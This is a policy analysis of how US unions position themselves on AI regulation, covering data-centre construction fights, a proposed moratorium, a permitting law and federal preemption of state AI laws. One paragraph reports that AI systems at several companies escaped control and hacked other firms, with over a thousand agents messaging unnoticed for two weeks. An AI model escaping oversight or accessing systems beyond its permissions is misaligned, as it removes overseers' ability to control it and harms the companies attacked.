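These numbers justify a campaign on workplace rules, but they are not evidence that members are indifferent to catastrophic risk, because the reported questions were all about employers.

Polls of voters suggest that union members would also support development rules if asked. In October, the Republican pollster Inquire surveyed about 500 likely voters in each of two states, and 85 per cent in Iowa and 87 per cent in Ohio supported government safety testing before companies release AI systems, Stanciuc reported. In a March poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the Pro-Human Declaration, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. That poll came from the campaign's own supporters,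 and the Inquire memo does not say who paid for its survey.

However, this kind of support is a poor guide to priorities. All ten measures in Inquire's poll got at least 73 per cent in both states, so the poll reveals little about which ones people would give up in a negotiation. Unions have to make that choice when they decide how to spend their lobbying budgets. The grocery workers' union, for instance, has seen its membership at Kroger supermarkets around Dallas fall from 12,800 in 2018 to 8,900. Its bargaining director, Bryan Wynn, partly blames software that tracks shoppers and cuts staff hours to match. A union in that position will reasonably spend its next lobbying dollar on scheduling rules.

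There is little evidence for another explanation, that union leaders dismiss the companies' warnings of catastrophe as a distraction from layoffs or a way to advertise how powerful their products are. Union leaders do distrust the companies, but their public complaints are about greed, speed and political spending, and they rarely accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger. Shuler said in April that the race to advance AI without guardrails was "reckless and dangerous". Weingarten treats the warnings from inside the laboratories as a reason to regulate, since the people giving them know the technology best.

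Unions' distrust of companies may better explain why they demand binding rules than when they made those demands. A union that considers company promises worthless will want binding rules on anything from bathroom surveillance to self-improving models.

Unions also have too few people who understand the technology, and few can spare a specialist to read a bill on model evaluations. Gwen Mills, the president of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE, told NOTUS that anyone trying to put guardrails on AI was "behind the curve". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said policy was "way, way behind". Many unions were looking for advice on how to research and bargain over AI. Wynn described negotiating "all day long" on clauses to stop employers shrinking the workforce by leaving jobs unfilled.

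This explanation accounts for only some of the facts. A union needs little expertise to endorse a bill, as the ironworkers did with SB 1047 in 2024, but it needs a good deal to write an amendment on audit standards. That helps explain why the unions that supported the California bills had little visible influence on the text. The explanation also fits the AFL-CIO's divided record. The part of the federation that employs technology specialists endorsed a ban on superintelligence in March, while the convention that set policy for all 65 unions addressed only workplace issues.

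The incidents of summer 2026 best explain the AFT's change of tone. By early September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In the OpenAI case, more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The AFT's July resolution did not mention loss of control, but by 20 September Weingarten was writing about extinction. Others on the left made a similar shift. A Common Dreams contributor wrote in August that the recent cybersecurity incidents had made concrete a danger previously understood only "in the abstract".

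But the incidents cannot fully explain the AFT's position, because the union had already endorsed a ban on superintelligence and on self-improving systems in March. They seem to have made its president willing to campaign for a principle the union accepted. They also do not explain why the AFT moved when most unions did not, since all union leaders had access to the same news.

The AFT differed from the others in several ways that probably mattered. Its academy had put its staff in regular contact with AI companies for a year, and Weingarten had worked with the Future of Life Institute's coalition since the spring. The union also had less to lose from a pause on frontier training, which would not directly harm teachers and nurses and might slow the development of products that worry them.

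Shuler also took part in the Pro-Human Assembly in September, according to the World Socialist Web Site. She has not followed Weingarten in calling for a pause, which would be much harder for her because the AFL-CIO represents both teachers and the electricians and pipefitters who build data centres. In October, as her federation worked on its bill, she said that "data centers will be built".

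## Why unions in different sectors disagree

Unions whose members gain work from AI, such as the electricians who wire data centres, tend to support AI projects. Unions whose members it could replace, such as truck drivers, try to slow the technology down. Many more union members, including nurses, keep their jobs but find that software changes how they do them, and their unions bargain over the terms. "One loses, the other might gain," as Arthur Wheaton of Cornell University put it in Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026).

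A federation cannot choose between member unions that disagree. The AFL-CIO's 65 unions pay dues and can leave, as the Teamsters did in 2005, so its officers avoid demands that a large member would see as an attack on its jobs, and they find data centres the hardest subject.

### What data centres bring the building trades

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is an alliance of 14 unions with more than three million members in the United States and Canada. One of them is the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), with about 900,000 members. IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) counts more than 1,600 data centres under construction in the United States and estimates that 45 to 70 per cent of a typical centre's cost goes to electrical subcontractors.

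Data centres account for a small share of national construction spending. Private spending on them was running at $50 billion in April 2026, or 2.3 per cent of all construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) puts the share at nearly 30 per cent, but with spending of $50 billion that would imply a construction industry of under $170 billion, so the figure probably refers to one category of building. Plautz also reports that data centre construction grew by more than 34 per cent in a year. The work is concentrated in a few trades and places, such as Northern Virginia.

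A building boom does not guarantee work for union members, since only about 11 per cent of American construction workers belong to a union. NABTU has therefore sought promises from the companies that pay for the buildings. In March 2026 it announced an agreement with OpenAI (*North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, 2026). OpenAI promised to support NABTU's apprenticeship programmes, and the two agreed to cooperate on "policy development" and "project entitlement", meaning permission to build. The first site under the agreement was a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, for OpenAI and the software company Oracle, where NABTU expected more than 2,500 tradespeople to work under union terms.

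Microsoft and NABTU began offering construction workers free AI courses in April, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). Meta signed a national partnership with NABTU in August (the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*).

The companies get skilled labour and political help. Unions can bring members to council meetings and speak to local legislators where a project is unpopular. NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law that this was part of what the alliance offered. The published terms of the OpenAI deal do not mention frontier safety laws, and there is no sign that the building trades have lobbied on them for the company.

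### How a limit on construction becomes a limit on AI

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to stop data centre construction. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense or liquid-cooled server racks that AI chips need. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

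- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- public policy prevents AI from displacing workers, and the public shares the industry's wealth;
- new data centres do not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, and need the local community's approval;
- new data centres create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labour agreements.

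The last condition gives the building trades most of what they ask for, but only after their work has stopped for an unknown period.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill's aim as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill would do this by limiting computing power. If a developer's largest cluster of chips can perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, it would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 29 days. A training run ten times as large would take more than nine months on the same cluster, so the developer would normally build a bigger one, which the bill would forbid.

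The ban would therefore slow the growth of training runs without stopping them. It would not require testing of existing models or prevent developers from finding better algorithms. It would also stop a data centre that ran only customer service chatbots. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are much narrower, since they require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk from a particular model. Passing the FRONTIER Act would not lift the ban, because the Act does not require federal approval before release.

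Data-center construction could move abroad under the moratorium, so the bill's sponsors included a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Opponents think China would gain anyway. Daly (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*, reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with a description of the moratorium as a "surrender flag". Daly considered the bill unlikely to advance. The House version had nine cosponsors when Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced it in June.

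National Nurses United has formally endorsed the bill. The union has not campaigned on frontier models, but its endorsement commits it, at least on paper, to supporting federal approval of AI products. Of the union leaders who stood with Sanders when he promoted the moratorium in April, only those from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown, though the Association of Flight Attendants has not formally endorsed the bill.

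Material interest does not fully explain these choices. The American Association of University Professors endorsed the moratorium but its parent union, the AFT, did not, although neither has many members who build data centres. Weingarten told reporters in May that the AFT was "deferring to the AFL-CIO", which suggests that loyalty within the federation decided its position.

### The campaign against moratoriums

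In May the IBEW asked all its members to urge Congress to oppose any ban on data centres and support strong labour standards for them instead. A month later Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that is considering the FRONTIER Act, backed a national moratorium. Mark McManus, president of the United Association of Union Plumbers and Pipefitters (UA), wrote to him that this was "little more than pandering". McManus (2026) said his members worked on more than 90 per cent of the country's data centres. But he accepted that AI needed "meaningful guardrails", so he objected to stopping construction rather than to regulating models.

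The ironworkers' record fits this distinction. In 2024 their California district council supported SB 1047, which would not have stopped anyone from building. Their international union joined the campaign against moratoriums two years later.

Construction unions have had more visible influence on data centre bills than other unions have had on frontier laws. Plautz described several cases from 2026:

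- In Maine, unions withdrew their support from a bill to study restrictions on data centres after legislators added a temporary ban, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.
- In Colorado, Senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to a bill on clean energy at data centres to win over labour, but a union coalition still opposed it and she withdrew it.
- In Pennsylvania, union leaders helped write Governor Josh Shapiro's proposed standards, which would require developers to pay prevailing wages and create at least 200 construction jobs.

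Unions opposed to limits on data centers have also suffered defeats. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, and Texas paused new grid connections weeks later, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*. Marzullo, who leads an IBEW local in New York, had opposed moratorium legislation, arguing that it would send union jobs to other states. That argument has force only against state bans.

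By September, construction unions and companies behind data centre projects were campaigning together through the American Infrastructure Alliance. Its members include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, the data centre operator QTS, which Blackstone owns, and several unions. TechRadar's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* puts the number of unions at seven. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) names five of them: the IBEW, the UA, the Iron Workers, the sheet metal workers' union SMART, and the insulators' union.

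The alliance plans to work with state and local officials on standards for data centres in 2027, in the hope of avoiding moratoriums. It is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. In its own poll in Ohio, 67 per cent of people viewed data centres unfavourably and 18 per cent favourably, but opinion reversed when the companies pledged low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. Because the alliance sponsored the poll, it is weak evidence of how people would respond if opponents could answer the pledges. The pledges also don't require companies to test the models they train at the data centres.

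### Are the jobs temporary?

Opponents of data centres often say that the centres create few lasting jobs, and the IBEW's own figures for one large project support this. The IBEW's *Support the Genesee County Stream Data Centers Project* promised more than 1,200 construction jobs a year for five years in western New York, then 125 permanent jobs, from an investment of $19.4 billion. The finished site would employ about a tenth as many people as its construction, but the construction phase would provide 6,000 years of work, which the permanent staff would take 48 years to match.

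Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch, quoted by TechRadar, says that only 23,000 people worked permanently in American data centres in 2024. Bloomberg Law counts more than 4,000 data centres, which works out to fewer than six workers each. Most sites may be very small, but the figure probably leaves out contractors such as guards and maintenance crews, and so understates the work somewhat. Even several times that number would be small compared with the construction workforce.

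The unions answer that every construction job ends. Jason Shedlock, president of Maine's building trades council, told Plautz that the industry "is about a string of temporary jobs". An electrician who spends two years on each of ten sites has a 20-year career. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator at the IBEW, told Hsu in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the union has contracts running years ahead and that its members will be upgrading equipment inside data centres for years. The moratorium bill would halt upgrades as well as new buildings, so it threatens that work too.

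This is a good answer to the claim that construction jobs don't count, but it depends on companies continuing to build. If AI investment slumped, the string of jobs would end even without a moratorium. It also doesn't answer Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, who objected to a short-term gain in union jobs "at the cost of the decimation of many, many long-term jobs", as quoted by The Real News Network. Employment figures from building sites cannot settle that dispute, which depends on how many jobs AI will replace and how many of those losses a ban on American construction would prevent.

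### The split over the permitting law

The same division appeared in late 2026 when Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). President Trump signed it on 3 December.

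According to Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the act sets deadlines of one year for shorter environmental reviews and two years for full ones, and gives opponents 150 days to sue. It also requires large data centres to pay for the grid infrastructure they need. NRDC, an environmental group, objects in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that judges could no longer suspend construction on public land when the government had skipped a required review.

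The building trades strongly supported the act. McManus said that in his industry "uncertainty means one thing: unemployment", and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write the act, predicted more than 100,000 mostly union jobs. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate advocacy site, lists National Nurses United, the National Education Association and several public employees' unions among the opponents. It also reports that the act threatens the jobs of tens of thousands of federal employees, which is reason enough for their unions to oppose it.

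Self-interest explains the other opponents less well. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents West Coast dockworkers, objected to shorter environmental reviews and data centres on public land, but its letter did not mention port automation. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, wrote mainly that communities should have a say over data centres. Nelson's letter was dated the day of the House vote and the ILWU's the day before, so neither could have changed many minds.

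BAAJA has no rules on AI models. But it should help companies add computing power sooner, while the moratorium bill would make them wait. The large AI companies said little about BAAJA in public, although NRDC found that it contained many of the Data Center Coalition's main requests.

### What the other unions want

Unions outside construction mostly want rules for their own industries.

| Workers | Rule sought | Usual legal form | Whom it binds |
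|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers (Teamsters) | A human "safety operator" in robotaxis and self-driving trucks | State vehicle law | The company running the vehicles |
| Nurses (National Nurses United) | Nurses' clinical judgement ahead of software; safe staffing | Hospital contracts and staffing laws | Hospitals |
| Performers (SAG-AFTRA) | Consent and pay for digital replicas | Studio contracts and laws on likeness | Studios and others who use the replica |
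| Writers | Limits on AI-written scripts; consent and pay for training | Studio contracts; copyright law for training | Studios; developers for training |
| Dockworkers | Limits on automated equipment; jobs alongside new machines | Port contracts | Terminal operators |

The Teamsters' rule would remove most of the savings from automation. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the "value proposition" of robotaxis was to get rid of the driver. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, responds that trucking is dangerous and unhealthy work. If the vehicles prove safer than human drivers, that would weaken the safety argument for requiring an operator but not the argument for protecting jobs. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

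A vehicle law binds whoever runs the vehicle. A haulage firm that bought self-driving trucks would be a user of the technology, not its developer. Waymo, Google's sister company, both develops its driving system and runs the robotaxis, so the law would bind it as a taxi operator, but not for how it trained its model.

Hospitals have used algorithms to estimate how many hours of care a patient needs, and software to automate shift handovers. Nurses say both miss things that experienced staff notice. Hsu reported that their union has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but has not been able to stop their use altogether. A staffing law is a stronger protection because it does not depend on the software. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, so a ward with 30 patients needs six nurses even if an algorithm recommends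 four. The AFL-CIO's June convention called for such ratios, according to North Shore AFL-CIO.

Performers and writers have reason to seek both contracts and legislation. After the 2023 strikes, the studios agreed to obtain consent before creating a performer's digital replica, and agreed that AI could not count as the writer of a script. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it. If a developer trains a model on an actor's films without the studio's involvement, the actor has no contract to enforce and must rely on the law. Copyright may not help the actor much, because the studio usually owns the film. So performers seek separate rights over their voice and likeness, while writers also want rules on training data, which would bind developers.

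Dockworkers rely most on contracts. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents them on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, won a six-year agreement in 2025 that kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied new semi-automated machines to additional jobs. On the West Coast, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union accepted in 2008 that employers could automate terminals, so its members have had to bargain over the effects. A union needs unusual power to win a ban like the ILA's. Dockworkers have that power because they can close a port, while call-centre workers have no similar way to stop customers from using a chatbot.

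### What the AFL-CIO's text settles

The AFL-CIO's convention dealt with the dispute in Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), by including a separate demand for each group. The resolution calls for union labour on data centres for construction workers, and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs for communities. For creative workers, it includes a clause on intellectual property.

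Each affiliate could therefore emphasise the parts of the resolution that suited it. SMART's *2026 AFL-CIO convention delegates plan a unionized future* (2026) reported a commitment to "good, union jobs on data centers". North Shore AFL-CIO, a regional body with members in many industries, summarised the same resolution without mentioning data centres.

Shuler calls the conflict between workers and communities a "false choice", and she is right about many local disputes. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution In Support Of High-Road Standards for Data Center Development* (2026) asks for both good union jobs and protection for ratepayers and natural resources. MLK Labor's *Resolution on Data Centers and AI*, from the Seattle area's labour council, describes building trades members laying pipes that carry waste heat from a data centre to a 37-storey office tower across the street.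 This environmental improvement provided construction work.

This kind of compromise sets conditions on construction, so it works only when everyone accepts that construction will go ahead. The resolution contains no limit on the number or size of data centres and no position on how fast AI should develop. Nelson told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions in one room to discuss how to make AI human-centred from the start, instead of adding labour provisions to what companies had already planned.

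The resolution also does not rank its demands, and a serious frontier safety law could force the federation to do so. In December, Weingarten called for a pause on potentially catastrophic AI systems, not on data centre construction, but a company that could not train its next model would have less reason to build a data centre for it.

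## Federal preemption and what each side would trade for it

Unions that disagree about data centres have jointly opposed preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In June 2025, six construction unions, including the electricians and the ironworkers, joined the nurses and flight attendants in a letter to the Senate opposing a bar on state AI rules (AFL-CIO, 2025).

Preemption has done more than any other clause to decide positions on federal AI bills. An audit duty binds only a few frontier developers, but a preemption clause affects everyone who has won a state AI law or hopes to win one, from performers who want control over their voices to parents who want limits on chatbots. Companies want preemption enough to accept duties they resist elsewhere. The software association BSA opposed California's SB 1047 unless legislators amended it, but supported the June 2026 draft of the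 Great American AI Act, which combined compulsory audits with a bar on state laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the same draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

### Ceilings, floors and temporary bars

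Preemption clauses differ in whether states may go further than Congress, how long the clause lasts, and which subjects it covers. The June 2026 draft, for example, barred states for three years from going further than Congress on model development.

| Clause | What it does | A state law that survives | A state law that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Stops states from asking for more than the federal law does on its subject | A rule on another subject, such as telling workers that AI monitors them | A 24-hour deadline for all incident reports, if the federal limit is 72 hours |
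| Floor | Lets states ask for more, but not less | The same 24-hour deadline | California's 15-day deadline |
| Time-limited bar, as in the June 2026 draft | Suspends state laws on model development for three years | Connecticut's limits on AI companions | California's AB 2013 on training-data summaries, until the bar expires |
| Bar on one subject, as in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act | Stops state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Probably AB 2013, which is not about catastrophic risk | Illinois's yearly audit |

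A federal floor takes almost nothing away from the public, because a company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline. But a federal bar on state laws on a particular subject can take away a great deal within that subject. The wording matters to performers' and writers' unions because they would lose AB 2013 for three years under the June clause but probably keep it under the July one.

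### Two defeats and an executive order

The first attempt at preemption offered no federal duties in exchange. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The vote on the whole budget was 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill exempted state laws that carried criminal penalties. The AFL-CIO objected in its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* that states would have to criminalise anything they wanted to regulate, and that ordinary people would lose rights they could enforce themselves.

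In the Senate, the clause's supporters shortened the ban to five years, added an exception for laws that apply generally, and made the ban a condition of new federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The AFL-CIO rejected the shorter ban. Its director of government affairs, Calemine (2025), told senators on 30 June that the compromise was in one way worse than the original, because it would have stopped states from enforcing even common law, the judge-made law under which people sue for negligence or fraud, if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

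Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium through that bill or an executive order, S&P Global (2025) reported. In a letter to the House on 20 November, the AFL-CIO (2025) cited a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that people want rules, but the question, as the federation quoted it, did not specify whether states or Congress should write them. On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

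Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of the federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

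That is a strong legal point, but the administration has influenced state laws without winning the argument in court. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on notices. EPIC said the new law lacked many of the original safety and testing requirements.

In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier safety bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado and Utah may have had other reasons, so the administration's pressure probably explains only part of what happened.

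Supporters of preemption also went back to Congress. In January Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for a temporary federal bar while Congress worked on a lasting framework. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Forty organisations replied that spring with a letter to Congress asking for "a floor, not a ceiling". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Economic Policy Institute were among the groups that led it. The signatories argued that Congress must set a baseline because some states have done nothing, but that states needed room to add to it because any fixed federal framework would go out of date as AI changed. The argument about going out of date is weaker against a temporary bar on state laws, which the House draft proposed soon afterwards. The AFL-CIO signed,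 but unlike in 2025, no construction union signed in its own name. The letter was mostly about AI at work, though, and the organisers may not have asked them.

### The June draft and the "hard no"

Unlike the 2025 attempts, the June draft included binding duties on frontier developers, including outside audits. In exchange, it barred states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Most of the federal duties would also lapse after three years, so Congress would have had to renew both the duties and the limit on states or let them expire.

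The draft left states a lot of power. They could still regulate the use and deployment of AI and enforce generally applicable laws, and people could still sue under common law, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Tech Times reported that states also kept their powers over civil rights, labour protections and consumer privacy. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* included laws on companion chatbots among those that would survive.

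The AFL-CIO's answer was a "hard no". Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union repeated the phrase in a joint statement, the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called the draft a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies at workers' expense, and said it would block responsible state laws and give billionaires "free rein" while AI was already doing harm in workplaces, schools and hospitals.

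Most of this criticism does not match the draft's text. Under the draft, a state could still forbid employers to dismiss people by algorithm, or require hospitals to let nurses overrule their software. The draft also provides for audits backed by fines of up to $1 million a day, which are hard to describe as free rein. Tech Times reported that the AFL-CIO had said the draft would stop states from protecting workers against algorithmic firing, wage manipulation and surveillance. The federation's letters against the 2025 moratorium list nearly the same harms, and they were right about that bill, which would have reached laws on all three.

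Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, made a more accurate objection. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes her as saying, "We oppose preemption of state authority to regulate the development and implementation of AI." The draft would have suspended state rules on development but not those on implementation.

The unions' best reply to the sponsors is that some harms at work begin in development. Suppose a state finds that a program for screening job applicants has learned from its training data to reject older people. Under the draft, the state could still punish an employer for using the program, but it probably could not require the vendor to test for bias before release, because the draft counted decisions about whether a model was safe to release as development. The employer would be liable for a fault that only the vendor could detect.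 The draft could also have preempted state laws on testing before use or on payment for creative work, both of which the AFL-CIO's principles request, if those laws bound developers.

Unions could also doubt that courts would respect the line between development and use. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, predicted that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause to strike down state laws. An employer that adapted a commercial model to set warehouse quotas would count as the model's developer, and might argue that a state limit on those quotas regulated how it built the model. The argument might well fail, since the draft protected laws on use, but the state would still have to pay to defend its law.

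Readers disagreed about whether the draft's preemption clause would override the three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not, while DLA Piper thought it could displace all three. Trahan's office said that Congress would "federalize" them.

The draft was also a poor bargain for unions. They would have lost some of the state power they had spent a year defending, in return for audits of catastrophic risk that most had never requested. The provisions for workers were modest, mainly a statement about AI in mass-layoff notices, better labour-market data and a study of aid for displaced workers. A coalition of advocacy groups argued in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) that Congress could pass the worthwhile provisions on their own merits and should not have to "buy" them with a ban on state regulation.

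The coalition was right in principle, but Republicans controlled the House and several of them wanted preemption. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who supported the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China. Her warning appeared in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A bill with audits and no preemption would probably have lost such members. The sponsors did not have the Democrats' support either. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, which the forty organisations had urged to put workers first, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The Information Technology Industry Council backed the draft.

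### The industry case

Matt Schruers, who runs the trade association CCIA, said on 1 December that some state online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He added that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might leave the states where compliance was hardest. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber, cited a California privacy rule on algorithms that was projected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars.

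These costs are real, but most come from rules on how companies use AI, which both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave alone. Industry's examples, like the unions' complaints about surveillance, therefore apply more to the 2025 moratorium than to the 2026 bills.

The case for preemption is stronger for catastrophic risk. A pandemic or a cyberattack would cross state lines, and even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle such risks. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, so a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. This approach would fail if two states recognised different auditors or set conflicting standards for the same safety plan.

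CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates how much the federal government would save from 2026 to 2035 if Congress displaced state laws that single out AI.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener starts with about $1.3 trillion of federal spending on consultants, lawyers and other professional services over ten years. He assumes that AI makes a worker 15 per cent more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that uniform rules raise AI use by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent saving, which he assumes contractors pass on in full to the government. He gives no source for the 20 per cent.

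The multiplication is valid only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If half of workers already use it and preemption raises the number of users by a fifth, only ten more in every 100 would start, and the saving would fall to about $20 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, which would be about $660 billion of extra output in that year. He builds up to this figure over ten years and assumes the Treasury collects 17.3 per cent of the extra output.

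But Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener compares a baseline with no gain from AI to a path labelled as GDP with preemption, which includes the whole gain. This in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if states kept their laws. In his text, he claims only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". He calls the estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast is the lowest of the four he considered, but a cautious forecast of AI's effect does not make the assumption about preemption cautious.

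The result changes in proportion to the share of AI's gain that depends on preemption:

| Share of AI's gain that depends on preemption | Extra tax revenue over ten years | Total with $39 billion from contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent, as CCIA assumes | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 50 per cent | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| 10 per cent | $56 billion | $95 billion |
| 1 per cent | $6 billion | $45 billion |

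CCIA offers no evidence for any particular share. It argues, plausibly, that legal risk and separate compliance programmes delay some products, but it does not measure the delay.

CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months earlier, used the same method but reached a very different estimate, with savings of up to $269 billion. Its estimate of contract savings was higher, at $65 billion, because Wagener assumed a 25 per cent productivity gain instead of 15 per cent. Its estimate of tax revenue was much lower, at $204 billion, because he turned an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth into a flat $120 billion of extra output each year.

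Wagener's earlier estimate was too low on its own assumptions. Extra growth normally accumulates, so the second year's gain is about twice the first year's. Allowing for this would have given about $6.6 trillion in extra output and about $1.1 trillion in revenue.

The bills in Congress would also do much less than CCIA's estimate assumes. Even if preemption caused all of AI's growth, the extra revenue in the first three years of Wagener's table would total only $51 billion. The June draft would have lasted three years and preempted only laws on development, so its share of any saving would have been even smaller.

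### A narrower bar, then a floor

The FRONTIER Act came seven weeks after the June draft. It bars states only from imposing "new" obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are safe. The summary gives no expiry date for the bar.

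The narrower clause changed several positions. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, but backed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock, who had thought the June draft harmful on balance, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", as quoted in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the same office. The July bill also added emergency powers over dangerous models, so the narrower clause may not explain the whole change.

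Other groups wanted more from the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), and AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, so an immediate bar on state laws could leave developers with no detailed standards for months. None of the supporters whom Trahan's office quoted in July was a union or a trade association.

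On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that replaced the bar with what she called "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

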